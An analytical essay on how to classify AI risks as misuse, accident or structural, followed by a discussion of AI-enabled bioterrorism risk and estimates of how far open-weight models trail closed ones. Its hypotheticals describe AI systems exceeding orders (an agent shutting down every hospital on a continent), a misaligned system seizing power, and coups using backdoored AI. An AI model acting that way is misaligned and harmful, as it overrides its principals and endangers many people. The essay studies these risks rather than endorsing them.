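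An AI agent can also do more harm than a malicious user intended. Suppose a man tells an agent to shut down the hospitals in one city, and it shuts down every hospital on the continent. He intended some of the deaths but not most of them. We can classify the disaster by asking what would have prevented each part of it. The agent would have harmed only that city if it had obeyed him exactly, and nobody if it had refused. Misuse therefore explains the deaths in the city, while the deaths elsewhere required both his order and the agent's misalignment. Hendrycks and colleagues list the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use, even though the agents may then act very differently from what anyone intended.

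The same problem arises when a would-be dictator builds a powerful AI system to take over his country but cannot control it, and the system takes power for itself. Rob Bensinger, in an online discussion of the two terms, counts this as an accident. He argues that the man's intention does not matter if the man is completely unable to achieve it, and that the outcome will look much like that of any other accident.

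That seems right about the outcome, but the motive may affect how likely it is. Someone planning to overthrow a government has good reason to avoid outside inspectors, who might have found the flaw. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group could use AI to seize power. A commenter on their work adds that anyone who tried this would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power instead, because they would have to trust the AI with the coup and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. The attempted misuse would then have helped cause the accident.

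### When the developer intends the harm

If the dictator's system had done what he told it to, Bensinger would call the disaster misuse, because he uses the word for disasters that the developers intended. Shah and colleagues use it only for harm that goes against the developer's intent. A company that used its own obedient AI system to overthrow a government would therefore be committing misuse by Bensinger's definition but not by theirs.

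The case does not fit anywhere else in Shah and colleagues' scheme either. Misalignment and mistakes both involve harm that the developer did not intend, and structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends. They discuss the danger that AI will concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it, since a person who can automate more of his plans needs less help from others. They also list lasting dictatorship among the structural risks, which they leave outside their paper's scope. But when someone sets out to become a dictator, the harm is intended. The gap is understandable in a paper about what a developer can do to prevent severe harm, because a developer's own safeguards offer little protection against the developer.

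An earlier definition of misuse does not have this gap. Shah and colleagues call their definition similar to the one that Brundage and colleagues gave in 2018, but the older one does not mention the developer's wishes. It covers any person or organisation that uses AI with the aim of undermining the security of others, so the 2018 report included governments that use automated surveillance to suppress dissent. One of the report's invented stories describes a surveillance system that works as its operators want. A man named Avinash grows angry about corruption, writes long rants online and orders materials for a protest sign and smoke bombs for the end of a speech. The official who comes to take him away tells him that he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy.

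Hendrycks and colleagues also classify as malicious use the use of censorship and mass surveillance to concentrate power irreversibly. Amodei puts such cases in a separate category in his 2026 essay. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes his names for three of the main risks: "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power". Misuse for destruction mainly concerns small actors who could gain biological or computer weapons. Misuse for seizing power concerns large actors, and Amodei thinks it could lead to a global totalitarian state.

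The two kinds of misuse depend on AI for different things. The man in the disease story wanted to kill but lacked the skill. A general or a head of government may already command enough weapons to take over a country, but needs thousands of people to go along with it. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, and any conspirator can talk to a journalist.

AI could remove much of that dependence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts a traditional coup, which requires many conspirators, with one that a small group could carry out using highly advanced AI. In its hypothetical scenario, an executive at an AI company and a few trusted researchers are the only people with unrestricted access to the company's next system. Without proper oversight, some of them start using it to consolidate power and pursue their own aims.

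A coup would be easier still in a country that had already handed much of its government or army to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a state that relies on AI that follows a dictator's commands for key functions. It also argues that automated armies could make coups more likely. A plotter might take over the systems by political means, through a cyberattack, or through a backdoor, a hidden way in built into the software. An insider might have planted secret instructions. At the extreme, one country, one company or even one person could hold almost all the world's power.

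These arguments are about systems that do not yet exist. They assume that AI could replace most of the people a coup needs, but not that it would disobey anyone. If a developer wants to seize power and his system helps him, the system is aligned with him. The commenter on *AI-enabled coups* remarks ironically that if someone told AI systems to take over a country and they handed the power straight to him, alignment would seem to be working. Better alignment in this sense would prevent the disaster in the grid story but make the coup more likely to succeed.

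A definition that depends on the developer's wishes also has to specify who the developer is. Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse covers the executive if he acts behind the board's back, because he is then going against the company's intent, but not if he controls the board. It also covers thieves who steal the system and use it for a coup, and a government that seizes a model from an unwilling company. It doesn't cover a government that trained its own model, although citizens could end up under the same dictatorship in all these cases.

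When comparing the two accounts, it makes more sense to ask whether a person intended the harm than to ask what the developer wanted. By that test, a deliberate seizure of power is misuse, whoever built the system, so the misuse account has to cover it. A dictatorship that became impossible to remove could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed far fewer people than the man in the disease story. Keeping dangerous capabilities away from outsiders would not help prevent it if the danger came from the people who already had them.

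Intention can still be hard to establish. A man who takes over a country may sincerely believe that he is saving it, so it is better to ask whether he meant to take power than whether he thought doing so was harmful. Intention is harder to judge when power is gained slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a company or country with a temporary lead in AI could make it permanent, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its own favour. The managers of such a company might break no law and want only to stay ahead of their competitors. If they are aiming for a position from which nobody could remove them, it is reasonable to call that misuse. If they reach that position without anyone having planned it, because every competitor was under the same pressure to keep growing, the harm is structural.

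## Structural risk and the objection to a two-way division

Competition can leave one company with permanent power even if nobody misuses AI and no system fails. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think such cases expose a general weakness in dividing risks into misuse and accident. Both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who used the technology badly or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Policy then tends to focus on the same step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools, and punishment for whoever was to blame. But the chain is often much longer, and governments could have intervened earlier.

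### Would changing one agent help?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a risk is structural by asking how much it would fall if one agent behaved differently. A risk that comes from a malicious user or a careless engineer should fall a lot. A structural risk would change little, because the situation would push other people towards the same result. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

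Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914. Armies mobilised by train, and because the timetables interlocked, a government had to decide quickly and could not mobilise only part of its army. In one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, largely through defensive decisions made under uncertainty, even though the trains ran as their builders intended. A single cautious government could have held back its own trains, but its neighbours would have kept to their timetables and might have caught it unprepared. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. If one government's ambitions were the main cause of the war, changing that government's behaviour would have prevented it, and the risk was not structural.

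The nuclear example concerns a possible future war. A state can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive for it to strike back, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. AI might help a rival process enough data to track submarines and missiles that used to be safe. A state that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war might not involve any AI systems, but AI would have made it more likely. A calmer leader on one side could not remove the danger, because the other side would still fear for its weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is.

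The third example is harder to classify. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

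A single different decision, to leave the brake on, would probably have saved the woman's life. It would have done less to reduce the risk of such deaths in general, because the same pressures would have affected the next decision and the next engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are interested in that general risk. Shah and colleagues use a definition that concerns the particular harm, so by their definition the crash was not structural, though the pressure behind it was.

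### Two directions of influence

AI changes people's incentives in the nuclear example, whereas in the Uber example existing incentives change how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat these as separate questions because the harm in the nuclear case may come from old-fashioned weapons, while the harm in the Uber case comes from the AI system itself.

AI could change incentives in many areas. If it helps hackers more than defenders, states will have more reason to break into one another's networks before a crisis begins. If it gives large companies a bigger advantage over small ones, markets may become monopolies. It also makes personal data easier to collect and sell, which rewards businesses for invading people's privacy.

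Competition between countries is the most worrying example of incentives changing AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons could fail. He said he thought the United States would turn to them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from acting at machine speed. A legislature or court can make every company in a country follow the same safety rules, but no authority above the states can do the same for armies.

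The two directions can also reinforce each other. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) treats such feedback loops as a separate class of structural risk. For example, a state that fears a rival's AI weapons might rush its own into service with little testing, which would give the rival a reason to hurry too.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, treats structural risk mainly as a perspective that people can take on any risk, including misuse and accidents, rather than as a fixed list of dangers. Suppose researchers release a language model because publication will help their careers, and a propagandist uses it to spread misinformation. The propagandist is misusing the model, but the researchers' incentives led them to make it available to him. It therefore makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.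 Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

One of them later wrote in a comment that even this mostly adds "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture, so deciding which is "mostly" responsible is of little use. That is sensible advice for investigating a single disaster, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to spend money on training engineers or on changing the rules for a whole industry, who needs to know how much of the problem comes from incentives.

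### Recklessness without a villain

Krueger goes further in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change, and that dividing it into accidents and misuse hides this. To him, "accident" suggests something unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who sets out to destroy the world and succeeds. He thinks almost nobody wants that, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

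Krueger therefore expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, without accounting for the harm to other people. He considers this the default for any technology that can harm others, unless governments regulate it. Structural risk in his sense can still end with a machine out of control. He points out that even Yudkowsky's stories of doom involve developers who race one another and teams who persuade themselves they can cut corners.

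The Uber crash fits this description well. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post objected to calling it just an accident, because the engineers must have realised their decision would make the cars less safe. They put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it would make little difference or that their jobs left them no choice.

Several replies to Krueger defended the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which he thought was how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's classification, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this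 a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

Wentworth and Shah are right that an accident can be foreseeable and somebody's fault. But as Seb Farquhar noted in reply to Wentworth, their examples do not refute Krueger's claim about where the danger comes from. Krueger could drop his objection to the word "accident" and still think that much of the risk comes from harm that people did not want but negligently allowed.

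The law has names for this middle ground. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists five degrees of responsibility:

- **Intent:** the person wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the person knew that the harm would be a side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knew that there was a chance of it.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known that there was a chance of it.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

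These terms describe the Uber engineers better than "accident" or "misuse" does. But they apply to one person at a time, so they are less useful in the nuclear example, where every leader might be acting reasonably given what the others could do. They may also be unpersuasive. Bensinger suggested that a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" will notice that he does not feel reckless and conclude that the warning is meant for someone else.

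Steven Byrnes defended the distinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, might kill everyone even though the people who switched it on did not want this, or because they did. Byrnes wants a way to tell these cases apart, partly because newcomers tend to think of the deliberate kind. Krueger doubts that the distinction is as clear as it looks, and describes people's intentions as incomplete specifications of what they want.

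Byrnes gave an example that does not fit neatly into either category. Two countries fight a war with AGI on both sides. The generals in each country want their system to win and accept that it will kill people, and together the two systems wipe out humanity. Each system did what its generals wanted, so Byrnes does not call this an accident, and he does not think either side necessarily misused AI. He agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for existential risk from AGI. They still disagree about how much such cases matter. Byrnes regards them as exceptions he can usually set aside, since a power-seeking system that kills everyone is clearly doing something its designers did not want. Krueger thinks the pressures that lead people into such situations are behind most of the risk.

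### Gradual disempowerment

The generals in Byrnes's example wanted to kill people, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which nobody attacks anyone and no AI system schemes to take over. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or by boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason may be that the systems need people to run them.

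In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and can be less responsive to them. Harmful ideologies have also had limits, because a community ruined by its ideology tends to lose out to competitors, and the ideology disappears with it.

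If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, the dependence on people ends. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not. Consumers lose influence as wages fall. A government that taxes AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and automated police could put down protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues expect each change to make the others harder to resist, because the companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

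Obvious remedies could also backfire. If the state pays everyone an income to replace their wages, people come to rely on a government that no longer needs them. In the milder version, they live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

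Changing one agent would achieve almost nothing here. A company that refused to automate would lose its customers to a competitor and go out of business. Chin likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, disputes the assumption that people lose out whenever they hand decisions to AI. It argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent and that an aligned AI might handle many problems much better, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. It estimates the danger from gradual disempowerment at about a tenth of that from extreme concentration of power or from misalignment, though this is only a guess.

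The reply shows that a handover need not be a loss, but it is weaker as an answer to the problem of competition. An AI system aligned with a company's managers might warn them that automation was going too far, but some competitors would still carry on. The warning would help only if many companies or governments agreed to act on it. Good AI advisers might make such an agreement easier to reach, but each party would still be tempted to break it.

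### Many small harms and one trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event with a single main cause, such as the paperclip maximizer. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms from many AI systems gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

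Kasirzadeh's scenario includes many malicious actors, among them whoever launched the cyberattack. The risk is structural because stopping them would leave the world just as fragile, and another shock could cause a collapse later. The scenario therefore combines misuse at the last step with a long build-up of fragility that nobody planned.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent loss. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is good evidence that a collapse could spread, but not that recovery would be impossible, since most of the economies and supply chains that the pandemic disrupted did recover. The argument that an accumulative catastrophe could happen is therefore stronger than the argument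 that it would be existential.

Jedlička (2026) raises another objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which is that both accounts include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it. In both, societies seem to slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against changes that threatened them. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that economic power would weaken it by influencing politics and culture. That might happen, but the tobacco industry, which they cite as an example of a corporate lobby that shaped both, eventually faced heavy regulation. Jedlička's alternative is still worrying, because he thinks that merely expecting very advanced AI could provoke major social conflict before the technology arrives.

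### A third kind of risk or a cause of the other two

Misuse and accident describe how a disaster happens, while structure helps explain why it was likely. Safety engineers make a similar distinction. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) separates accidents from hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident but have not yet done so. Pressure to switch off a car's brake is a hazard even if the car never hits anyone. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on three past technological disasters to argue that AI companies could drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety procedure.

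In most cases, structure is an underlying cause of misuse and accidents. Suppose the chatbot in the disease story had weak safeguards because its developer rushed to release it before a competitor. The man still misused it, and arresting him in time would have saved two million people. But other developers would be under the same pressure, and the next man might find another chatbot with weak safeguards. Likewise, the disaster in the grid story would still be a case of misalignment even if the operator had kept its poor measure of success because better inspections would have cost more than its competitors were paying.

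The nuclear crisis, gradual disempowerment and the war between two AGI systems could each happen without anyone misusing AI and without any system disobeying, so it is reasonable to call them a third kind of risk. Neither keeping AI away from malicious people nor aligning each system with its developer would be enough to prevent them. Shah and colleagues add that each may need its own solution, and that many would require new norms or institutions, which are hard for a single developer to create.

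## The argument from access to dangerous capabilities

The misuse argument is about what people who want to cause a disaster could do with much better help from AI. It differs from arguments about structural risks, which can end in disaster without anyone wanting it. The misuse argument has five premises.

1. Some people want to kill on a mass scale.
2. What stops most of them is a lack of skill.
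3. AI can supply the skill.
4. Access to AI systems that can do this will spread.
5. Defences will not improve fast enough to compensate.

If all five are true, more people will both want to cause a catastrophe and be able to, and one of them will probably succeed eventually.

None of the premises requires the AI system to have goals of its own. Noah Smith makes this explicit in a post on his blog, Noahpinion. He imagines a bright sixteen-year-old in 2029 who, after a classmate rejects him, decides that humanity doesn't deserve to live. The boy finds a Chinese model online with its safeguards removed and asks it for a virus that would kill everyone. The model designs a hundred viruses and finds a laboratory that will make them, and most of humanity dies. Smith still calls the model "well-aligned", because it does what the boy tells it and nothing more. His off-the-cuff estimate of the chance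 that AI-enabled bioterrorism will bring down civilization is about 10%.

### Ability without the training

Amodei takes his main idea about misuse from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned roughly 25 years before Amodei's essay that new technologies would empower "extreme individuals". Large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability. As long as only a few highly trained people have the ability, individuals and small groups pose a fairly limited risk.

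Amodei suspects that people with the ability to cause a catastrophe are less likely than others to want to. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei thinks such cases become famous because they are unusual.

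The years of training needed to become a virologist usually turn away disturbed loners, although nobody designed the training for that purpose. AI could give such a person a virologist's skill without those years of study. Amodei is less worried about a model reciting facts than about it guiding an average person through a process that takes weeks or months, the way technical support helps someone fix a computer. *Dark Speculation* (2025) credits a similar idea to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In his version, very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, and AI lets people who want to use one acquire the skills to make it.

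Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's argument. He replies that only highly able people succeed at attacks that take great ability, even if most people with the motive are less able. Crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings, attract a different sort of person. The reply is reasonable, but it means we cannot use records of successful attacks to estimate how many unskilled people would carry out such attacks if they could.

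Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. They treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number, so ten times as many capable people would mean ten times the risk. If Amodei is right that people who complete this training are less likely than others to want to cause mass harm, the risk would rise more than tenfold, because the additional people would not have needed the training.

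### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) makes the same kind of argument about technology in general. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

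Szilard might have kept the secret for a while, but other physicists would have found it, and eventually any inventive science student could have. A government could ban nuclear physics, but curious people would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, the survivors live under constant surveillance, and anyone found with the wrong materials is executed on the spot.

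Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals who are determined to commit crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation. People also have widely varying motives, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people, some 600 times the death toll in the disease story.

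The residual can be a tiny fraction of humanity. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, one person probably could not devastate civilization, since moving hundreds of bombs into hundreds of cities would still be hard. But among billions of people, hundreds might each destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

A weapon that is harder to make can be just as dangerous if each use does more damage. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But he thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years if the same five people could spend that year making a disease that kills billions after a single release. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

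AI could bring about this second situation without anyone inventing a new weapon, if it made an existing but very difficult method manageable for five semi-skilled people. Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way. He also stresses the dangers of relying too heavily on governance, a concern that applies to Bostrom's remedies, which include far more policing and surveillance.

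### Attempts and the chance of success

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a standard formula from risk assessment, in which the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism is the rate of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a successful attempt. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 1,000 people want to kill on a mass scale and 1% of them try each year, which makes 100 attempts in a decade. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If AI raises the chance for each attempt to 1%, the ten-year risk rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though people are no more malicious and on average 99 of the 100 attempts still fail.

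| Attempts in ten years | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | about 10% |
| 100 | 0.3% | about 26% |
| 100 | 1% | about 63% |
| 10 | 1% | about 10% |

In the last row only a tenth as many people try, and the risk falls back to about 10%. So a mistake about how many people would try matters as much as an equally large mistake about how much AI would help them.

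The example treats all attempts as equally likely to succeed and independent of one another. But one well-funded group might have a better chance than a hundred loners combined. A failed attempt might alert the police and make the next one harder, or it might give other people the idea. And if success looked more likely, more people might try, so AI could increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds.

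An attacker has to complete several steps, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. With five steps at 50% each, the chance of completing all five is about 3.1%. If AI makes one of those steps certain, the total doubles, but only to about 6.3%. If one step has a 0.1% chance of success, even perfect help with the other four can't raise the total above 0.1%.

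Some help with every step can therefore raise an attacker's chance of success more than complete help with one. Raising the chance at all five steps from 50% to 80% would increase the overall chance from 3.1% to about 33%. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson for a mathematical argument that easing several steps effectively shortens the chain. It also includes a subjective judgment that ESM3, an AI model for biological design, could ease four of the seven steps in the usual account of a biological attack. An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a step. If two independent methods each have a 50% chance of working and either would be enough, the chance of completing that step is 75%.

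Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo shows how much a single step can matter. According to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, the cult made the nerve agent sarin but never worked out how and where to release it effectively. If it had, it could have killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told the site that researchers understand this operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory work, which most tests of AI models examine.

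### Why so few people try

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that terrorism is rare because most people don't want to commit it and are busy with other things. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet its deadliest biological attack in modern times is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Swiss life scientists in a project described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) knew of only one large case of misuse, the same anthrax letters, although many of the tools had been available for years. Most of them rated the risk as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats.

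This record is good evidence that biologists rarely want to kill people. It is weaker evidence about everyone else. The people Amodei worries about have never had the chance, so his argument predicts the same record.

Amodei himself raises a better objection, which he says he has rarely heard from others. People who want to kill many strangers may not want to do it with a disease, even if AI makes that possible. A disease could easily infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular victims. It also doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. A project lasting months may demand more patience than most disturbed people have, however good the instructions are.

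Amodei nevertheless considers this very flimsy protection. Ideologically motivated terrorists can be patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and the motive needs to arise only once. He also notes that murderers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. The present lack of interest in biological weapons could therefore last for decades, or end after one widely reported attack. He doubts that attacks will begin as soon as they become widely possible, but thinks the risk of a major one is serious across millions of people and several years.

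Amodei has probably shown that some people want to kill millions. Aum Shinrikyo did, and perhaps so do some people who never made a plan. But neither Amodei nor his critics can say how many there are, and the risk depends heavily on that number. School shootings show that some people without much skill will kill when they can, but someone who wants to kill classmates may not want to kill millions.

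A government could also try to shrink the apocalyptic residual directly. Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who has written a reply to Bostrom, proposes doing this through deradicalization. Deradicalization would help against every weapon, including those nobody has thought of. But it could hardly reach everyone, and a method as easy as Bostrom's glass and battery would leave almost no room for failure.

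### Skills, materials and the choice of biology

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that information is usually needed only at an early stage of a biological attack. The attacker must still make the agent and spread it, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill. As of the end of 2024, the paper found no empirical study that connected the information people get from chatbots to their success at these later steps. If the later steps are hard enough, better information barely changes the chance that an attack succeeds.

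There have been false alarms before. In 2003, writers predicted that home molecular laboratories were not far off, and in 2008 one asked readers to imagine a world where practically anybody of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) includes among its "myths" the idea that do-it-yourself biology would offer terrorists the knowledge and tools they need. The earlier predictions are a reason for caution about the new ones, but they were mostly about cheaper tools and wider training, while the present argument is about an AI tutor that can notice a beginner's mistake and explain what went wrong.

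Many non-specialists still struggle to use specialised tools. The Transformer journalist, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and found the results hard to understand. A chatbot could explain the terms, but putting the information together would still have been exhausting. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects this to become easier over the next few years, as AI agents learn to run such programs for users and report the results in ordinary language.

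Amodei accepts that producing a biological weapon still takes enormous expertise, but he thinks that models without safeguards may be close to being able to guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process. Only experiments can test this claim. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that automated laboratories and DNA synthesis may turn some physical obstacles into problems of information. AI might then make some steps much easier that it can barely affect today.

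People worry more about biology than about nuclear weapons mainly because nuclear materials are hard to get. No chatbot can provide several kilograms of enriched uranium. By Bostrom's count, only nine states had nuclear weapons as of 2019, and no group outside a government is believed ever to have had one. In terms of the five-step example, one of a nuclear terrorist's steps has a probability of success close to zero.

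The corresponding obstacle in biology is lower. In 2017, scientists with no harmful purpose built a horsepox virus, a harmless relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered for about $100,000. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and notes that US federal law did not require suppliers to screen their orders. A nuclear terrorist would also need another bomb for every city. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains that biological agents, unlike other weapons of mass destruction, can copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster.

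Compulsory screening of DNA orders could raise the obstacle again by making materials harder to get, whether or not the buyer had used AI. Amodei supports screening in addition to safeguards on models, not instead of them.

### How quickly access spreads

A company can refuse a dangerous request only if the request reaches its servers. The spread of dangerous capabilities therefore depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag as the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model to match it.

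In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated how far open models lag behind the best closed models. They did this for the research organisation Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier estimate, from October 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China, with American models in five fields.

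Other estimates concern only cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute published one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Lee and Barry (2026) published a later one for Epoch in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* gives the newest general figure, for which Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models needed to reach earlier frontier scores.

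| Estimate | Date | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General, some not public | about 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | about 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which developers could not have seen, it was closer to one released eight months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag on those tests may be closer to eight months.

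It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its 2026 figure was shorter, which is worse for defenders. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a Tom's Hardware article from late November 2026, reports that the lag of Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, could grow to nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have become better at preventing distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

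All these figures describe closed models that open ones have already matched, and the newest closed models may take longer to match. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, and found that it was still well below the leading closed models on cyber tasks, although its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so the lag in biology, which matters most to the argument, could be longer or shorter.

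Developers can withhold a model's weights or delay their release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai at first gave its model GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments in August. By mid-October, Lee and Barry were calling it the leading open-weight model, so the restriction seems to have given defenders about two months at most.

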